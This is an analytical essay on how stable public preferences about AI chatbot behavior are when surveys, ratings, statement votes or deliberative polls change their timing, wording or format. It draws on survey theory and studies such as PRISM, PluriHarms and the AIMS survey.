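# How stable are public preferences about AI behavior when the way of asking changes?

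## What would it mean for public preferences about AI behavior to be stable?

Companies that build AI chatbots have to decide how their products behave, including whether a chatbot announces that it is a machine, which sources it relies on, and how much it may joke or flatter. Since 2023, some of these companies, along with academic researchers, have put such questions to the public by running surveys, paying people to rate chatbot replies, collecting votes on short statements, and bringing samples of citizens together to talk. They hope the results can guide design. That only makes sense if the answers are reasonably stable, meaning that they would be much the same if researchers asked again or asked in another sensible way.

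Survey researchers have doubted since the 1960s that public preferences are stable, even on subjects that long predate chatbots. The same person often gives different answers to the same question a few months apart, and small changes to a questionnaire can alter the result for a whole country.

### One question, four formats

A researcher could use at least four elicitation formats to ask the public whether a chatbot should be as humanlike as possible. *Meta Community Forum* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that a very similar question was on the agenda of a forum that Meta and Stanford University held in October 2023. An elicitation format is the combination of the question's wording, the answer options, the information people get, whether they may discuss the question, and when they are asked.

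In a survey, people read a sentence such as "AI chatbots should be as humanlike as possible" and mark how much they agree, often with "don't know" as an option. They answer alone, within seconds, and usually with no other information.

People who rate model answers see two replies to the same message, perhaps one that consoles a user in the tone of a friend and one that gives the same advice in impersonal prose, and they pick the better one. As *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes, a second model usually then learns to predict such choices, and developers tune the chatbot to score well on its predictions. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anyone who wants to use such data to learn what the public thinks about humanlikeness has to infer it from many separate choices.

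In statement voting, participants write short statements online ("A chatbot should never claim to have feelings") and vote agree, disagree or pass on what others wrote, without debate. Software can then group participants who voted similarly, and organizers may rank the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree with the statement.

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a sample, give its members a briefing with arguments on both sides, have them talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. A control group takes only the two surveys.

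One person could agree with the survey sentence, prefer the impersonal reply, vote for the statement about feelings and finish the deliberative poll undecided. These responses don't strictly contradict each other, because the four tasks differ in content as well as form, but they don't give a developer a single answer.

### Five tests

The most direct test of stability, called test-retest, is to ask the same people the same question again later, with nothing relevant changed. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. They define a person's response stability as the share of times the person gave their more frequent answer to a repeated question, so giving the same answer eight times out of ten scores 80%. Even someone who answered by tossing a coin in all ten sessions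 would score about 62% on average, because one side of the coin always comes up at least half the time.

Researchers can also keep the content the same and change the wording or order. Slovic's 1995 review of experiments on choice, *The Construction of Preference*, uses the term description invariance for the principle that a preference should not depend on how the options are described. A framing effect violates this principle. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues note that people choose differently depending on whether they read that a treatment has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, although the two are equivalent. An order effect is a change caused by the sequence of questions or options.

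Under Slovic's companion principle, procedure invariance, people's preferences should stay the same whichever method they use to answer. Someone who picks the friendly chatbot over the impersonal one should also rate it higher. Comparing answer formats is a fair test of this only if the formats pose the same question.

Deliberation is a different kind of test because the organizers change something relevant on purpose. Its effect is usually measured by the difference in differences, which is the change among participants minus the change in the control group over the same period. If support for humanlike chatbots fell from 60% to 50% among participants and from 60% to 57% among controls, deliberation would account for 7 of the 10 points.

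The last comparison is across samples, meaning other countries or another company's panel of volunteers. A difference between samples may be real, since Germans and Brazilians may want different things. The comparison shows how far a result from one sample applies to others, and it depends on measurement invariance, the condition that a question means the same thing to each group. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. "Humanlike" is surely at least as ambiguous, since it will suggest fluent speech to some people and a machine that pretends to care to others. Each respondent could give the same answer every month for years, so repeating the question would not reveal that they understood it differently.

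### Individuals and totals

Suppose 1,000 people answer the humanlike question and 600 say yes. A month later, 120 of those 600 say no, while 120 of the other 400 say yes. Aggregate stability, which concerns only the group's overall result, is perfect because the share in favor is still 60%. Individual stability, how often the same person gives the same answer, is 76% because 24% of the respondents switched. Even 76% somewhat overstates how consistent people are, because two unrelated rounds of answers with 60% yes in each would match 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

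The overall share can also change when most people keep their answers. If 100 out of 1,000 people moved from no to yes and nobody moved back, only 10% would have changed their answer, but the share saying yes would rise from 60% to 70%. The change in the share depends on the difference between the numbers of people switching in each direction, while individual stability depends on their sum.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a survey in which interviewers asked the same Americans in January and June 1980 whether their country should try hard to get along with Russia. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% could have done so by chance. Yet the overall share favoring cooperation went from roughly 41% to 43%, and the share favoring a tougher line from roughly 33% to 29%.

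Which kind of stability matters depends on how the preferences will be used. A company needs stable pooled preferences to write one rule for all its users, and it also needs stable individual answers if it wants to fit a chatbot to each user. Studies often test only one of the two. Boerstler and colleagues, for example, state that they measure stability within participants and do not test whether the pooled judgment changes.

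A steady total is also weaker evidence of stable preferences than it seems. If a thousand people with no view each answered yes or no by tossing a coin, the yes share would stay near 50% from one survey to the next, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Random switching cancels out in a large sample, but a new question format can shift answers in one direction, and recruiting more respondents does not remove that shift. In an experiment that Slovic describes, 67% of respondents who had to choose between two road safety programs chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives in only 4% of cases.

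### Four accounts of what an answer is

Political scientists and psychologists have offered four main explanations for why answers change when the way of asking changes. These explanations differ on whether people have a preference to measure.

The most reassuring possibility is that people have settled views which surveys measure badly. Zaller and Feldman attribute this position to the political scientist Christopher Achen, among others. On this account, citizens hold stable "true attitudes", and their answers fluctuate because they have trouble mapping those attitudes onto the vague language of a question. Each answer is the true view plus an error, so averaging many answers should recover the view unless the errors all lean one way, which they might. Slovic quotes a comparison of values, on this account, to body temperature, which exists and which people report as best they can, "possibly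 with bias". Zaller and Feldman object that the "error" typically makes up half or more of the variance in answers to attitude questions, and that nobody has said what it consists of.

Philip Converse had drawn a harsher conclusion in 1964. In Zaller and Feldman's summary, he held that answers change mainly because many people have no meaningful attitude on the issue and politely pick an option almost at random, giving what are called non-attitudes. In its pure form, this account holds that people either have an opinion that never changes or have no opinion. Zaller and Feldman regard this as an extreme claim that Converse intended only for highly abstract issues. Ghafouri and colleagues found something like a non-attitude in chatbot ratings, where one rater scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They chose their cases from ratings that had already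 diverged, so the example shows what a non-attitude might look like but is little evidence of how common non-attitudes are.

Asking people the same question repeatedly will not easily show whether Achen or Converse is right. Achen's fixed views with random error and Converse's mixture of fixed views and random answers both produce a steady total while many individuals switch. Who switches is a better clue, because it should mostly be people with no interest in the subject if Converse is right, whereas if Achen is right, switching should be more widespread and increase as questions get vaguer.

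Slovic argues that people often form a preference while they are answering. His main evidence comes from two bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. The safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic thinks this happens because naming a price draws attention to the sums of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds. Such reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

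Constructed preferences in this sense differ from non-attitudes because they shift systematically, so a researcher who knows the format can predict the direction. The shifts are also hard to eliminate. Skeptical economists tried for years to remove the reversals and eventually did so in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which a survey about chatbots provides. Slovic limits his claim about construction to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and chatbot behavior will be more familiar to some respondents than to others.

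Zaller and Feldman's account leaves more for a researcher to find. They assume that most people have reasons on both sides of most issues and answer by averaging over the reasons that come to mind, which depend on chance and recent thoughts. A teacher in their data wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and did not mention schools, but the teacher's underlying opinions need not have changed.

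Suppose seven in ten of a person's thoughts about humanlike chatbots are favorable. If one thought, drawn at random, decides the answer, the person will give the same answer on two occasions 58% of the time. If the majority of three such thoughts decides it, the figure is 66%. So people who think harder should give more consistent answers. A question that brings one side to mind should also shift the overall results toward that side. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of respondents would let communist reporters into the United States, but 73% would do so if interviewers had first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters.

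None of these writers had all five tests in view, so several of the predictions below are inferences from what they wrote.

| Test | Settled views, reported with error | Non-attitudes | Constructed preferences | Sampled considerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | Individuals wobble around a fixed view; the total holds | Some people never switch, others switch at random; the total holds | Answers hold while the format and the cues stay the same | Ambivalent people switch; the total holds unless events change what comes to mind |
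| Wording and order | Small shifts, larger for vague or slanted questions | Shifts only among people without a view | Predictable shifts that move the total | Shifts toward whatever the question brings to mind |
| Answer format | The same ranking of options, with more or less noise | Results depend heavily on whether "don't know" is available | Rankings can reverse | Shifts where a format prompts more thoughts, or different ones |
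| Deliberation | Little net movement unless people learn something | Large movement as people form a first opinion | Movement that follows the briefing and may fade | Movement toward newly heard reasons, then steadier answers |
| Samples | Real differences, if the question means the same to everyone | Differences follow how many people have thought about the issue | Differences follow local conditions of asking as well as values | Differences follow which arguments circulate in each place |

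The accounts can each be right about different people or different questions. For example, someone may have a firm view on whether a chatbot should disclose that it is a machine but no view on how chatty it should be.

### Changing one's mind

Suppose a woman says yes to humanlike chatbots, spends a weekend hearing how some users become attached to them, and then says no. She has failed a consistency test, but she may have had a real preference on both days and a good reason to revise it. Zaller and Feldman caution that two interviews are not enough to distinguish a systematic change of attitude from random fluctuation. They use panels with three to five rounds, which suggest that nearly all the instability in answers to ordinary political questions is random, but those respondents had not just received a briefing and heard from an expert panel.

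Slovic might not regard the woman's weekend as a distortion. He endorses the idea that people who design surveys on complex values should work as "architects" who help respondents build a defensible answer, whereas surveys usually try to find an answer that already exists. On this view, a good process matters more than an unchanged result, and the organizers are responsible for the answers they help build.

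A later interview can help distinguish learning from construction. Simon et al. (2008) tracked preferences that had shifted while people were making a decision. The shifts had receded to baseline after a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another, as one would expect if people had constructed them for the occasion. Knowledge should last longer, though people also forget. Organizers could also give separate groups different but fair briefings. If the groups reached the same preferences, that would suggest learning. If each group moved toward the emphasis of its own briefing, that would suggest the format had produced much of the result.

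An answer that stays the same over time can also be misleading, because people may remember what they said and repeat it. To make participants less likely to notice a repeated case, Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' positions on the screen and reshuffled their characteristics between repetitions.

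## Do people give the same answer when they are asked again?

People almost always repeat their answer when the choice is easy, but they switch fairly often when it is close. The best evidence comes from two kidney-allocation experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, which tracked individuals more closely than any of the chatbot data discussed below. The experiments are not about chatbots, but researchers use choices of this kind to train AI tools for allocating scarce medical resources.

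### Kidney choices over two weeks

Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. They completed ten sessions, one each weekday for two weeks, and in each session made 60 choices between two fictional patients. In Study One, the patients differed in the decades of life they would gain, their number of children, their drinking and their criminal record. In Study Two, they differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Most pairs were random and new, but six were repeated in every session (twice per session in Study Two). The researchers designed three of these six to be easy and three to divide people.

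In one of the easy pairs, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and could work 30 hours a week, while the second would gain 10 years, could not work and was much heavier. Participants chose the first patient 99.7% of the time. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years and work twice as many hours, but was obese, had waited three years and had no dependents. Participants' choices in this pair split 53 to 47.

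| | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 30 | 82 |
| People included in the analysis | 19 | 52 |
| Stability on the three easy pairs | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Stability on the three pairs meant to divide people | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

Only one of the pairs meant to be divisive in Study One actually divided people, and it had the lowest stability of the three.

A stability of 86% means that 14% of answers depart from the person's usual choice. Two answers drawn at random from the same person will differ more often than that. For example, someone who picks the same patient 90% of the time will give two different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Given the averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report for Study Two, two answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time on the divisive pairs and 1% to 2% of the time on the easy ones.

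*How Stable Are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023), which Boerstler and colleagues cite, tested sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which people say whether someone should sacrifice a few lives to save more. Between 8% and 20% of participants reversed their judgment. The reversal rate for the divisive pairs is near the top of that range, but the similarity may be partly coincidence, because people choose between acting and doing nothing in a sacrificial dilemma and between two acts in the kidney task.

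The kidney figures probably overstate how consistent people are. Boerstler and colleagues left out everyone who gave fewer than 300 of the 600 answers, which removed more than a third of each sample. They also discarded any session with a failed attention check and recruited only people with an approval rating of at least 98% on earlier Prolific tasks. People who stay with a repetitive task for two weeks are presumably more careful than average.

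### Why people switch

Carelessness doesn't explain much of the inconsistency. Average stability in Study Two was 93.1% over all the repeated pairs and 92.1% among answers that took at least nine seconds, so excluding quick answers didn't raise it. People took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice. On the pair that split 53 to 47, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 seconds for the rest. Misclicks were also rare. Participants in Study Two had to confirm every choice in a window, and they went back less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs.

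The amount of information on the screen doesn't seem to be the main cause either. All three divisive pairs differed on all five characteristics, but so did one of the easy pairs, and answers to that one were 99% stable.

Participants switched answers more often when the choice was a close one for them. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each patient characteristic, using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices. Adding up the weighted characteristics gives each patient a priority score for that participant. On the divisive pairs, the further apart the two patients' scores were, the more consistently the participant chose (a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 would be a perfect match). This result may be partly circular, because the weights come from all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, which made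 up a fifth of Study Two. Someone who kept switching on a pair would therefore tend to get weights that make the pair look close.

These results fit badly with the pure form of Converse's theory, in which people either have a fixed view or answer at random. In Study Two, each pair came up as many as 20 times. On one divisive pair, about 20 participants chose the same patient every time, another 20 or so did so between 80% and 99% of the time, and only nine fell below 70%. (The published counts add up to slightly more than the 52 people analyzed.) Someone answering at random would have only about a 1% chance of choosing the same patient at least 16 times out of 20. The people in the 80% to 99% group therefore leaned one way without being settled. We would expect this if they had considerations on both sides, as Zaller and Feldman suppose, or a fixed view that they applied with some error.

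Boerstler and colleagues also mention that a participant who switches answers may be indifferent. Someone who gives two patients equal priority and picks either one is following a stable rule. This is a problem for developers because close calls are also the most informative about where a person's priority shifts from one patient to the other. An algorithm that learns only from easy cases will have to guess the close ones.

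The researchers then tested whether people weigh the characteristics the same way from day to day. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's answers and used it to predict the choice between patients in every possible pair (5.76 million pairs in Study Two). Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of these pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. Some disagreement is inevitable when a model is trained on at most 60 answers, so the researchers repeated the analysis with simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule. Two models of the same simulated participant agreed on 88.6% of pairs.

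Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 79.6% and 88.6% as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. They may be right, but random mistakes could also explain the gap. The simulated participants never make mistakes, so real people with fixed priorities who occasionally slipped would also fall short of 88.6%. The researchers are also surprised that people agreed with themselves only about six points more than they agreed with strangers. However, the models used to compare different people drew on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data. With only one session each, two strangers' models would probably have agreed less often. Developers would most want to know how well a model trained on a person's answers from one day predicts that person's answers a few days later, but the researchers did not test this.

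### Repeated ratings of chatbot replies

Companies that train chatbots rely more on ratings of replies than on choices like these, and in their datasets the same person rarely rates the same reply twice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a partial exception. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They rated each reply by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded its position as a number from 1 to 100, which the raters never saw.

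Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart. In 71 of those 136, the messages or replies differed slightly, so some raters may have noticed a real difference. The researchers excluded these 71 pairs and any whose replies came from different models. This left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 35 points on average, and the researchers sorted them into four types.

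| Type | Cases | What the researchers inferred | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Nothing in the exchange to have a preference about | An accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | Several reasonable standards, and the rater used a different one each time | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
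| Measurement artifact | 4 | The rater misread the reply or the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A real view that is not yet firm | A reply agreeing that anyone who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

The 57% in this table applies only to the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues selected because the scores disagreed. It doesn't estimate the share of non-attitudes among all chatbot ratings, or even among all unstable ones. They don't say how many exact repeats received matching scores, so the rate of inconsistency for identical exchanges can't be calculated. They also sorted the cases themselves, partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. All 18 inconsistencies over greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes, which the sorting criteria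 almost guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot observe what raters were thinking, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference could produce the same scores.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. The 56% figure probably overstates how inconsistent people are. In an appendix, the same similarity threshold yields 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 55% of them count as inconsistent. That is about 30 pairs per rater, close to the 36 that a rater would generate by scoring four different replies to each of six opening messages. If the larger count includes different replies to the same message, many of these "inconsistencies" are just people liking one reply better than another.

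PRISM's design gives further reasons for caution. Participants first saw up to four replies from different models, and then two replies at a time from whichever model they had scored highest. A decent reply might get 90 next to three bad ones and 60 next to a better one, and a participant who wanted to continue with a particular model had a reason to push its score above the others. The two later replies could also be identical, particularly when the user had only typed a greeting, so some of the 44 cases may be two copies of one reply rated side by side. A 50-point gap between them would be odd, but it wouldn't show that the participant had changed their mind over time. The interval between the other repeats was probably short as well, since the whole task, including a survey, took 70 minutes on average.

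Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds noise to each person's ratings, because placing a reply on a scale is harder than picking the better of two. A single slider position therefore seems imprecise, but raters may still be consistent about which of two replies they prefer. If someone scores every reply 20 points lower in one conversation than in another, the order of the replies stays the same, and a developer who uses only the order would be unaffected.

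PRISM also contains questions much closer to a rule for AI behavior. Before the conversations, participants rated how important it is that a language model is factual, creative, safe and so on. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with fairly little disagreement. Ratings for whether a model should reflect the participant's own values averaged 54 and varied widely. If the kidney results carry over, answers about factuality should be very stable and answers about values much less so. Kirk and colleagues asked these questions only once, so their data can't test this.

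### What noise does to a majority

Suppose that a share p of the public truly favors some rule for chatbots, and that each person gives the wrong answer with probability e. The people who say they favor the rule are then the true supporters who answer correctly plus the true opponents who slip:

observed share = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

With p = 0.70 and e = 0.15, the observed share is 0.595 + 0.045, or 64%. An error rate of 0.15 is realistic for a contested question, because participants in Study Two went against their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time on the divisive pairs.

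Rearranging the formula shows that errors multiply the distance from an even split by 1 − 2e. In this example, a true majority 20 points above 50% is observed as 14 points above. The majority stays on the same side as long as people answer correctly more than half the time.

The shrinkage still causes problems. A company that adopts only rules with two-thirds support will reject this one, although 70% of people want it. A smaller lead is harder to tell from a tie, so in this case a researcher would need about twice as many respondents for the same confidence. Noise also makes the public look more divided than it is. People make more errors on close questions than on easy ones, so the distortion is worst where opinion is already split.

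Boerstler and colleagues argue that unstable answers make it hard to be sure which patient people really prefer in the pair that split 53 to 47. But if people were equally likely to slip either way, the true split would be slightly wider, at about 54 to 46. The small sample is a greater problem. With only 52 people, the margin of error is around 14 points in either direction, too wide to tell which patient is preferred when the split is this close.

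### When the errors lean one way

The reassuring part of this argument assumes that supporters and opponents are equally likely to give the wrong answer by mistake. If 55% of people truly consider a request to a chatbot harmful, but they answer wrongly 20% of the time and everyone else does so only 5% of the time, the share who call it harmful in the survey is 0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.05, or 46%, so the majority view appears to be a minority one.

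Ghafouri and colleagues think something like this happens in judgments of harm. Their data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and a request for help with child trafficking marked the top. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. They then simulated a small rating project by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking the majority verdict. They report as their main result that removing the less consistent raters flipped that verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

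The details don't quite support that number. In the appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when only the consistent raters took part, and for another 11 when only the inconsistent raters did. The total of 28 prompts, or 18.7%, may be the source of the headline figure, though Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain it. They also describe the 13 points as the shift in the average rating after filtering, but it is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall average by roughly half as much. The flips are also partly due to the prompts, since Li and colleagues deliberately filled their set with borderline cases, where a small shift can change the verdict.

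A larger problem is that nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so its measure of inconsistency doesn't show whether people repeat their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues measured how widely a person's scores varied across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, compared with random sets of that person's scores. (They also compared pairs of reworded prompts, but that tests wording, not repetition.) On this measure, a rater who gives 15 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods looks less consistent than one who scores every self-harm prompt between 80 and 95, though the first rater may simply be reading more carefully.

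This matters because the "inconsistent" raters were also the more permissive ones. Dropping them corrects a bias if their scores are mistakes, but if they are drawing distinctions that others ignore, it removes a point of view and flips verdicts as a result. Li and colleagues generally lean toward the second reading of such data, and they built PluriHarms on the idea that disagreement between raters carries information about their values. A real retest could decide the matter. If the same 100 people rated the 150 prompts again a few weeks later and the permissive half contradicted itself more often, the case for filtering would be much stronger. Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether filtering would improve a trained model.

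### Noise or a real change of opinion

In principle, comparing answers given after short and long gaps can separate noise from change. If each answer is a fixed view plus a random slip, two answers from the same person should match about as often after a month as after a day, whereas if people are changing their minds, matches should become rarer as the gap grows. The kidney data would allow this comparison over two weeks, but Boerstler and colleagues report stability scores that pool all the sessions. Zaller and Feldman's panels pointed to noise on ordinary political questions, but opinions about AI could easily be different because AI itself keeps changing.

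*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey to track changes over a longer period. It compares a nationally representative sample of 1,232 American adults from late 2021 with another of 1,169 from spring 2023. The questions were the same, but the researchers excluded anyone who had taken part before, so the comparison can show only whether the overall results changed, not whether individuals changed their answers. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely move a result by more than about four points.

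Over those 17 months, Americans became more likely to attribute mental faculties to AI, more concerned about its welfare and more threatened by it. Opposition to building sentient AI also grew, and by 2023, 69% supported banning sentient AI. Support for granting it legal rights hardly changed, from 37.2% in 2021 to 38% in 2023. Random answering errors cannot explain these results, because they would not move several answers in a consistent direction while leaving another almost unchanged.

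The most likely cause of the shift is that the world changed. In June 2022 a Google engineer argued publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and ChatGPT appeared that November. AIMS is therefore a record of opinion responding to events, not a strict retest. The questions may also have come to mean something different to people. Someone who read "AI" in 2021 may have pictured a robot from a film, and by 2023 the same person may have pictured a chatbot they had used. The AIMS questions are about what AI is and whether anyone should build it, not how a chatbot ought to behave, so the shift doesn't apply directly to questions about tone or disclosure. The 2023 wave is also more than three years old.

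OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) makes the much stronger claim that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". The report attributes this finding to many of the ten teams that the company funded to try out ways of collecting public views on AI behavior. But OpenAI gives no figures, and doesn't say which answers changed, by how much, or whether the same people answered on different days. If a team polled 100 new people each day, two daily results could differ by as much as 14 points by chance, even if nobody changed their mind. The mix of participants could also have varied from day to day, and OpenAI notes that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behave.

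How a company should respond to daily swings depends on their cause. OpenAI suggests that a process for collecting public input might have to be repeated often enough to catch meaningful changes. Participants in one team's project seem to have wanted something similar, since on average 85% of them backed a clause calling for regular updates to the policy as new issues arise and AI develops. That makes sense for changes like those between 2021 and 2023. But if the daily swings are mostly noise, a company that followed each new result would keep rewriting its chatbot's rules for no reason, and it would do better to average the results over many days.

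## How much do wording and question order change the answers?

Averaging over many days removes random switching between answers, but not a bias that every day's questionnaire shares. Wording and question order are the obvious sources of such a bias, and their measured effects on opinions about AI vary widely. Some broad opinions barely moved when researchers changed the wording, but in one set of harm ratings, the scores for two versions of supposedly the same request differed by an average of 15 points out of 100.

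### New words or a new question

Rewording a question tests whether a preference is stable only if the question's content stays the same. One way to check is to ask whether someone who fully understood both versions could answer them differently without contradicting themselves. For example, it is contradictory to accept a treatment because 90% of patients survive it and refuse it because 10% die. Adding "if the user is informed" to a question about humanlike chatbots introduces a condition, so someone can consistently oppose such chatbots in general and accept them in that case.

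Adding a word to a question can change what it asks about, and the result is easy to mistake for a wording effect. In 2023, Anthis and colleagues gave one sample of Americans a set of moral statements about "robots/AIs" and gave another sample the same statements about "sentient robots/AIs". In the first sample, 46.2% thought it wrong to physically damage them without their consent, compared with 65.1% in the second. Support for granting them legal rights was 26.8% in the first sample and 37.7% in the second. These big differences aren't framing effects. The questionnaire defined sentience as the capacity for experiences such as happiness and suffering, so the word gave people a reason for moral concern that the other version lacked, and it made sense for the answers to differ.

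Unchanged answers are reassuring only if the content of the question was unchanged too, because people sometimes seem to ignore a change in content. In a survey of 2,000 Americans described in *General attitudes toward AI*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) asked four groups about job creation and job loss. Three groups were asked about the next 10, 20 or 50 years, and the fourth was given no time frame. Appendix C of the report shows no detectable difference between the groups. The respondents may have expected the same outcome at every date. But about a quarter of each group answered "don't know", and many of the others may have been reporting a general feeling about AI regardless of the date in the question.

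### Three pairs of similar prompts

The most direct wording test on chatbot data uses PluriHarms, whose harm ratings run from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 281 cases, one person had rated both versions. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

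| Request | Average harm, version A | Average harm, version B | Raters who moved more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| How to reverse-engineer an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| How to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

In the app pair, more than a fifth of the raters changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average rating changed by only about one point because the increases and decreases canceled out. The wording may not have caused these changes. PluriHarms did not repeat any prompts, so we can't tell how many raters would have changed their rating by over 30 points after reading the same words again.

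The reactor pair is stronger evidence. Random slips would be very unlikely to lower the average rating from 91 raters by 15 points, so something in version B must have made the request seem less harmful. This is a framing effect only if the two versions are equivalent, and a single researcher made that judgment. In version A, someone asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms". In version B, someone asks for a plan to "maximize reactor power output" while suppressing automatic shutdown. A rater could reasonably picture a saboteur in version A and a reckless plant operator in version B.

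The app pair has a similar problem. In version A, a security researcher wants to find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and version B doesn't say this. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a protective purpose as a real difference in another pair, about household items that people use to injure themselves. They expected raters to find the request less harmful when the user wanted to know the risks to avoid them. Raters did find it less harmful, but by only 5.3 points, about a third of the gap in the reactor pair.

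Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a follow-up survey with 15 participants and two pairs. They report that about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores, but this is only two people, which is too few to add useful evidence.

### What to call the machine

People may call the same software an algorithm, a computer program or AI. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments, with mostly British participants, to test whether the name matters. In the first, 397 people each saw one of ten names, with no further description, and rated what it referred to. The name accounted for 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 18% for capability and 11% for complexity. It made no detectable difference when the participants then judged whether the thing would do better or worse than a human at 13 tasks, such as forecasting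 the weather and diagnosing mental illness. Langer and colleagues suggest that when people make a direct comparison with humans, they may treat every name as meaning "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read about an employee called Chris. Either a human manager or a system with one of six names assigned him maintenance work or evaluated his calls with customers. People rated the decision as fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted both of these, and a "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". The name had no detectable effect on a seven-question scale of procedural justice, perhaps because small shifts on single questions averaged out. Of the six names, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best fairness and trust ratings for evaluating Chris's calls and the worst for assigning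 his work.

Langer and colleagues conclude that the name given to a system can determine whether a study replicates. They repeated an experiment by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" that assigned work. They also found no significant difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it less than the manager when it had any of the other four names. However, one of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so the name can't explain why the result changed. Each group in this comparison also had only about 45 people, so one name can easily reach significance while another just misses it, even if both have the same effect. The direct comparisons between names are better evidence that names matter.

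These are not pure framing effects, because participants knew almost nothing about the system apart from its name and had to use the name as information. For example, they could infer that a "robot" has a body and a "statistical model" doesn't. The label might matter less in a survey about a familiar chatbot. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and "artificial intelligence" probably makes people think of different things now.

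Zhang and Dafoe found no effect of the name on a broader question. They randomly varied whether people read that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" required careful management. Overall, 82% agreed, and the average answers to the three versions differed by less than a tenth of a point on the agreement scale, which could easily be chance. Yet people do distinguish between technical terms. In a separate experiment, Zhang and Dafoe asked which of ten products used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, showing each person only one of the terms. The term affected the answers for nine of the ten products. People evidently think the terms cover different things, but the call for careful management is so bland that most people agree with it whichever term is used.

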